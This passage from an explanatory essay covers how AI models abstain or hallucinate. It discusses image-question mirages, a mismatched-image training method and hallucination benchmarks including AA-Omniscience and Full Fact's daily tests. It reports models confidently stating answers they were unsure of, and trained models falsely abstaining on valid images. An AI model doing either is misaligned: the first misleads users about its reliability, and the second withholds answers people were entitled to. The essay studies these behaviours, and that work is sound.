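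| Necessary part of the image masked or cropped | Diagrams | 26.2% |
| Relevant text or page removed | Documents | 86.4% |
| Numbers or table columns corrupted | Documents | 71.4% |
| Question about a period the document doesn't cover | Documents | 64.8% |
| Contradictory caption, unit or currency | Documents | 37.6% |

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when evidence is absent but try to reconcile evidence that is damaged or contradictory. The document results mostly fit this, but masking or cropping the necessary part of a diagram produced the fewest abstentions of all. Their more detailed explanation, which fits both sets of results, is that models abstain when the gap is obvious, as with a missing page, but a diagram with one part masked still looks like a problem to solve. The Minecraft experiment with supplied passages suggested something similar. Each diagram category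 has only 48 to 80 questions, so small differences between them mean little.

### Training with blank and wrong images

Ahmed and colleagues addressed the gap they had identified in ordinary training data by pairing each of 3,000 questions with its correct image, a black image, another image from the same field and an image from a different field. For example, a question about a chest X-ray might appear with a different patient's X-ray and with a photograph of a street. The model learned to answer only when the image was correct, and otherwise to say what was wrong with it. Because the question stayed the same, the model couldn't use its wording to determine which response was right.

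Before this stage, they trained the projection between the vision encoder and the language model to match questions with their images. They also proved that a model which ignores the image can't minimise a certain contrastive loss. The proof does not explain their results, because they used a different loss in practice. When they tried the loss from the proof by itself, mirages remained about as common as before.

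The full training worked on all ten models tested, in 15 runs. It reduced mirages on blank and wrong images from 45.0–88.2% of responses to 2.9–18.1%. On MMStar, a benchmark not used for training, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy with the right images stayed within one point of the original. Training on generic refusals did not have this effect, so the improvement depended on the mismatched images.

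Blank images no longer produced any mirages. Most of the remaining mirages involved another image from the same field, where the model has to notice that the specific evidence is missing rather than that the image is the wrong kind. People also found these cases difficult. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140, compared with 13 of 140 cases with blank images.

The training also caused false abstention on valid images, at a rate that was hard to predict. Across four runs of the same model that differed only in random seed, the false abstention rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. A developer using this method would have to measure it for each trained copy.

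## How often released systems abstain

Most of the experiments on training and hidden states used small open models, so they are weak evidence of how often the systems people use decline to answer. OpenAI's 2025 SimpleQA figures are a useful starting point, though the two models they compare are now old. Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 51 more than the older o4-mini and got only two fewer right. If both models knew roughly the same facts, about 96% of those extra abstentions replaced wrong answers.

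OpenAI mentions that some models score close to 100% on SimpleQA, presumably with the help of a search tool. A model that can find every answer has no reason to abstain, so comparing how often current systems abstain requires harder questions.

### Three scores from the same responses

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, launched such a test in November 2025. AA-Omniscience asks factual questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) sorts responses into correct, incorrect, partly correct and not attempted, and reports three scores:

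accuracy = correct / all questions

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Accuracy uses right-or-wrong grading, and the net score also subtracts 1 point for each error. The hallucination rate is the number of errors divided by errors plus abstentions. It can be misleading because it leaves out correct answers. If a model gets 40 questions right and 20 wrong and abstains on 40, its hallucination rate is 20/60, or 33%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it had declined, the rate doubles to 20/30, or 67%, even though the number of errors hasn't changed.

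The table puts results from both tests in the same form. Artificial Analysis highlights only some of each model's figures, but two of them are enough to calculate the rest. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the net score is 54 and the hallucination rate is 11%. If *c* is the share of correct answers, then *c* − 0.11(1 − *c*) = 0.54, so *c* is about 0.59.

| Model | Test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Net score | Hallucination rate |
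|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Omniscience v1 | 54% | 41% | 5% | 13 | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | Omniscience v1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Omniscience v1 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

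The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and the last two rows come from Artificial Analysis's results at the start of November 2026. Only rows from the same test are comparable. Version 1.1, introduced in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Models scored almost the same on its public and private questions (a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models), so training on the public ones doesn't seem to have raised scores much.

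### Knowing more and abstaining less

Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also more than four times as many wrong ones. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 leads 68 to 59, and the two tie at a penalty of about half a point. At a penalty of 3 points, which suits a user who wants answers only when the model is at least 75% confident, Carbon would score about 44 and Fable 5.1 about 2. These calculations assume the responses stay the same, although a model told about the higher penalty might abstain more.

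Claude Opus 5.5 came between them with a net score of 48. Its accuracy was at most 66%, so it was wrong on at most 18% of the questions. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but was not among the top three on net score. At that hallucination rate, it would have made the top three if it had answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly, so it abstained on, or only partly answered, about half of them or more.

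A model with very little knowledge can also have a low hallucination rate. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on an earlier list from Artificial Analysis, at 1%. A model that declined every question would score 0%. According to OpenAI, it may be easier for a small model to identify its limits. For example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can simply abstain when asked a question in that language, while a model with a little knowledge has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

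arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) goes further and argues that training on large amounts of factual data teaches a model to always have an answer. It quotes Omniscience hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. Five models from four developers can't establish an effect of size, especially when the sizes of the closed ones are guesses. The figures are better evidence that strong models differ enormously in how often they abstain when they don't have the right answer.

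### Changes from one version to the next

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led because it rarely gave wrong answers, while the next-ranked models, from OpenAI and xAI, relied more on accuracy. The level of caution can change between models from the same developer. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 topped both the index and the accuracy ranking but came 15th at avoiding wrong answers, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

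One of the clearest changes came between Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy stayed almost the same (Artificial Analysis later listed the two at 56% and 55%), while wrong answers fell from 41% to 22%. Raising the confidence threshold for answering would normally lose some correct answers too. Either nearly all the least confident answers were wrong, or the newer model had a better signal of which answers were right, or it had learned enough new facts to make up the loss.

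OpenAI's models moved in the same direction. GPT-5.5 had led Artificial Analysis's accuracy ranking with 57%. On the first version of the test, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 and an accuracy of at most 65%, so it answered at most 21% of the questions wrong, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5.

Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions without outside sources, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy (correct answers minus incorrect ones) was slightly lower. If its other responses stayed the same, slightly under half of the extra answers must have been right. A lower threshold for answering would produce roughly this pattern.

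Some errors in released models may instead come from how a model expresses its preference. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a "surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A benchmark that records only the final response would count these together with errors the model did not suspect.

### What a score can't reveal about its cause

These comparisons are between finished models, so the change could have come from pretraining, fine-tuning, preference data or reinforcement learning. They also don't measure how often a model abstained on a question it would have answered correctly. Measuring that would require a second run without the option to abstain.

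Some products' scores include answers from more than one model. Fable 5 passes certain requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index, mostly science questions, and that Artificial Analysis included the older model's responses in the score. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores with the substitute answers and another that counted each refusal as a failure. If a tester recorded these safety refusals as questions not attempted, a model could appear to be abstaining because of uncertainty when it was only refusing to answer biology questions.

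OpenAI also tested GPT-5.2 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, using a language model with web access to look for factual errors in the responses. This captures mistakes that a quiz of obscure facts would miss. But an error rate can fall because a model knows more, searches better or attempts less. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra, but that figure alone doesn't show which of these changes caused the drop.

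### The same questions every day

Chatbot users get whatever combination of model, instructions and search results the company is running that day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, tests that combination more directly. Full Fact put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. Its staff then annotated by hand the repeated responses to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that five models were tested.

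Full Fact scored chatbots on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency comes closest to abstention, since it includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limits. None of the five scores measures how often a chatbot abstains, so the results don't fit in the table above.

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. When they failed, they often made claims they couldn't support. Some presented outdated information as current or didn't recognise that a policy had changed. Where rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several gave one nation's rule as if it applied everywhere. If a user hasn't said where they live, the chatbot should either ask or explain the differences.

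Full Fact found a handful of clear failures of consistency, which covers changes in answers both over time and with the wording of a question. One model "abandoned a coherent answer altogether". Asking the same question daily helps in interpreting such changes. A chatbot with a fixed 90% chance of answering correctly would be wrong on about seven of 70 days, scattered at random. An update to the model would more likely cause a lasting change from a particular date. Changing search results could cause either pattern, so even a daily record may not identify the cause.

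The answers a model gives through a developer's programming interface may also differ from those people see in an app. In an earlier trial, Full Fact tested three Gemini models, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 through their programming interfaces because it couldn't tell which versions people were using in apps or online. Google responded that the false claims "were consistently debunked" on the Gemini website. Both results could be accurate, since a search tool or a different system prompt can change whether a model commits to an answer.

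A larger study suggests that general models rarely abstain on questions about public services. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested models on more than 22,000 queries, and they tried to answer almost all of them, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. The quality of the answers varied widely. Showing the models example answers made their responses shorter but less accurate, with more material that the government's website didn't support.

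### What users do when they get no answer

If users abandon a system that abstains, its developer has a commercial reason to lower the threshold for answering, however leaderboards score abstention. There seems to be little public evidence on whether users leave over abstentions. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people were less satisfied with refusals than with wrong answers, but they weren't using a product they had chosen and could leave.

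*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that some users of the British government's website assistant got no answer in a trial because they had phrased their question in a way the system couldn't answer with confidence. The team then had the assistant ask clarifying questions when a request was ambiguous. It now answers 88% of the questions within its scope, and the team plans to raise that figure.

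The team evidently treats a missing answer as a problem to fix. Clarifying questions are a good fix because they give the system more evidence instead of making it guess more readily. But an answer rate doesn't measure whether the additional answers are right, and trying to raise it could encourage either clarifying questions or more guessing.

Users may not punish wrong answers as much as they should, because they often miss them, whereas an abstention is obvious. Computer Weekly reports that the Open Data Institute warned that people follow incorrect automated advice because they overlook signs of error or trust the system over their own judgement. The one in nine in YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* are daily users who say they have never encountered a hallucination. Some may have been lucky or asked easy questions, but given the error rates above, others have probably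 failed to notice.

User behaviour can also affect a system directly. ChatGPT's GPT-5 had a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says OpenAI continuously trained the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct. If users switched away after an abstention more often than after a wrong answer, the switching and preference signals would favour whichever model guessed more, while the correctness signal would work against it.

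### What developers disclose

Developers publish more about the results of their training than about how they train. In its Model Spec, OpenAI says it prefers abstentions to errors, and it reports that its newer models hallucinate less. But its article on the SimpleQA comparison doesn't explain what made gpt-5-thinking-mini abstain on half of the questions.

Anthropic separates abstentions from errors in its system cards, so readers can see how each changes between versions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its April 2026 card, gives results for Claude Mythos Preview on an internal set of hard questions, without web search. The model was right on 60.1% and unsure on 12.9%, so it was wrong on about 27%. *Behold Mythos!* notes, however, that Anthropic disclosed little about how it trained the later Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

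Developers have most clearly described how they trained models to decline to answer for older open models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Researchers can also examine those models' hidden states and compare what the developers report with what the training changed inside the network. Outsiders can't do this for Gemini 4 Carbon or Fable 5.1, although the two differ much more in how often they abstain than in how accurate they are.
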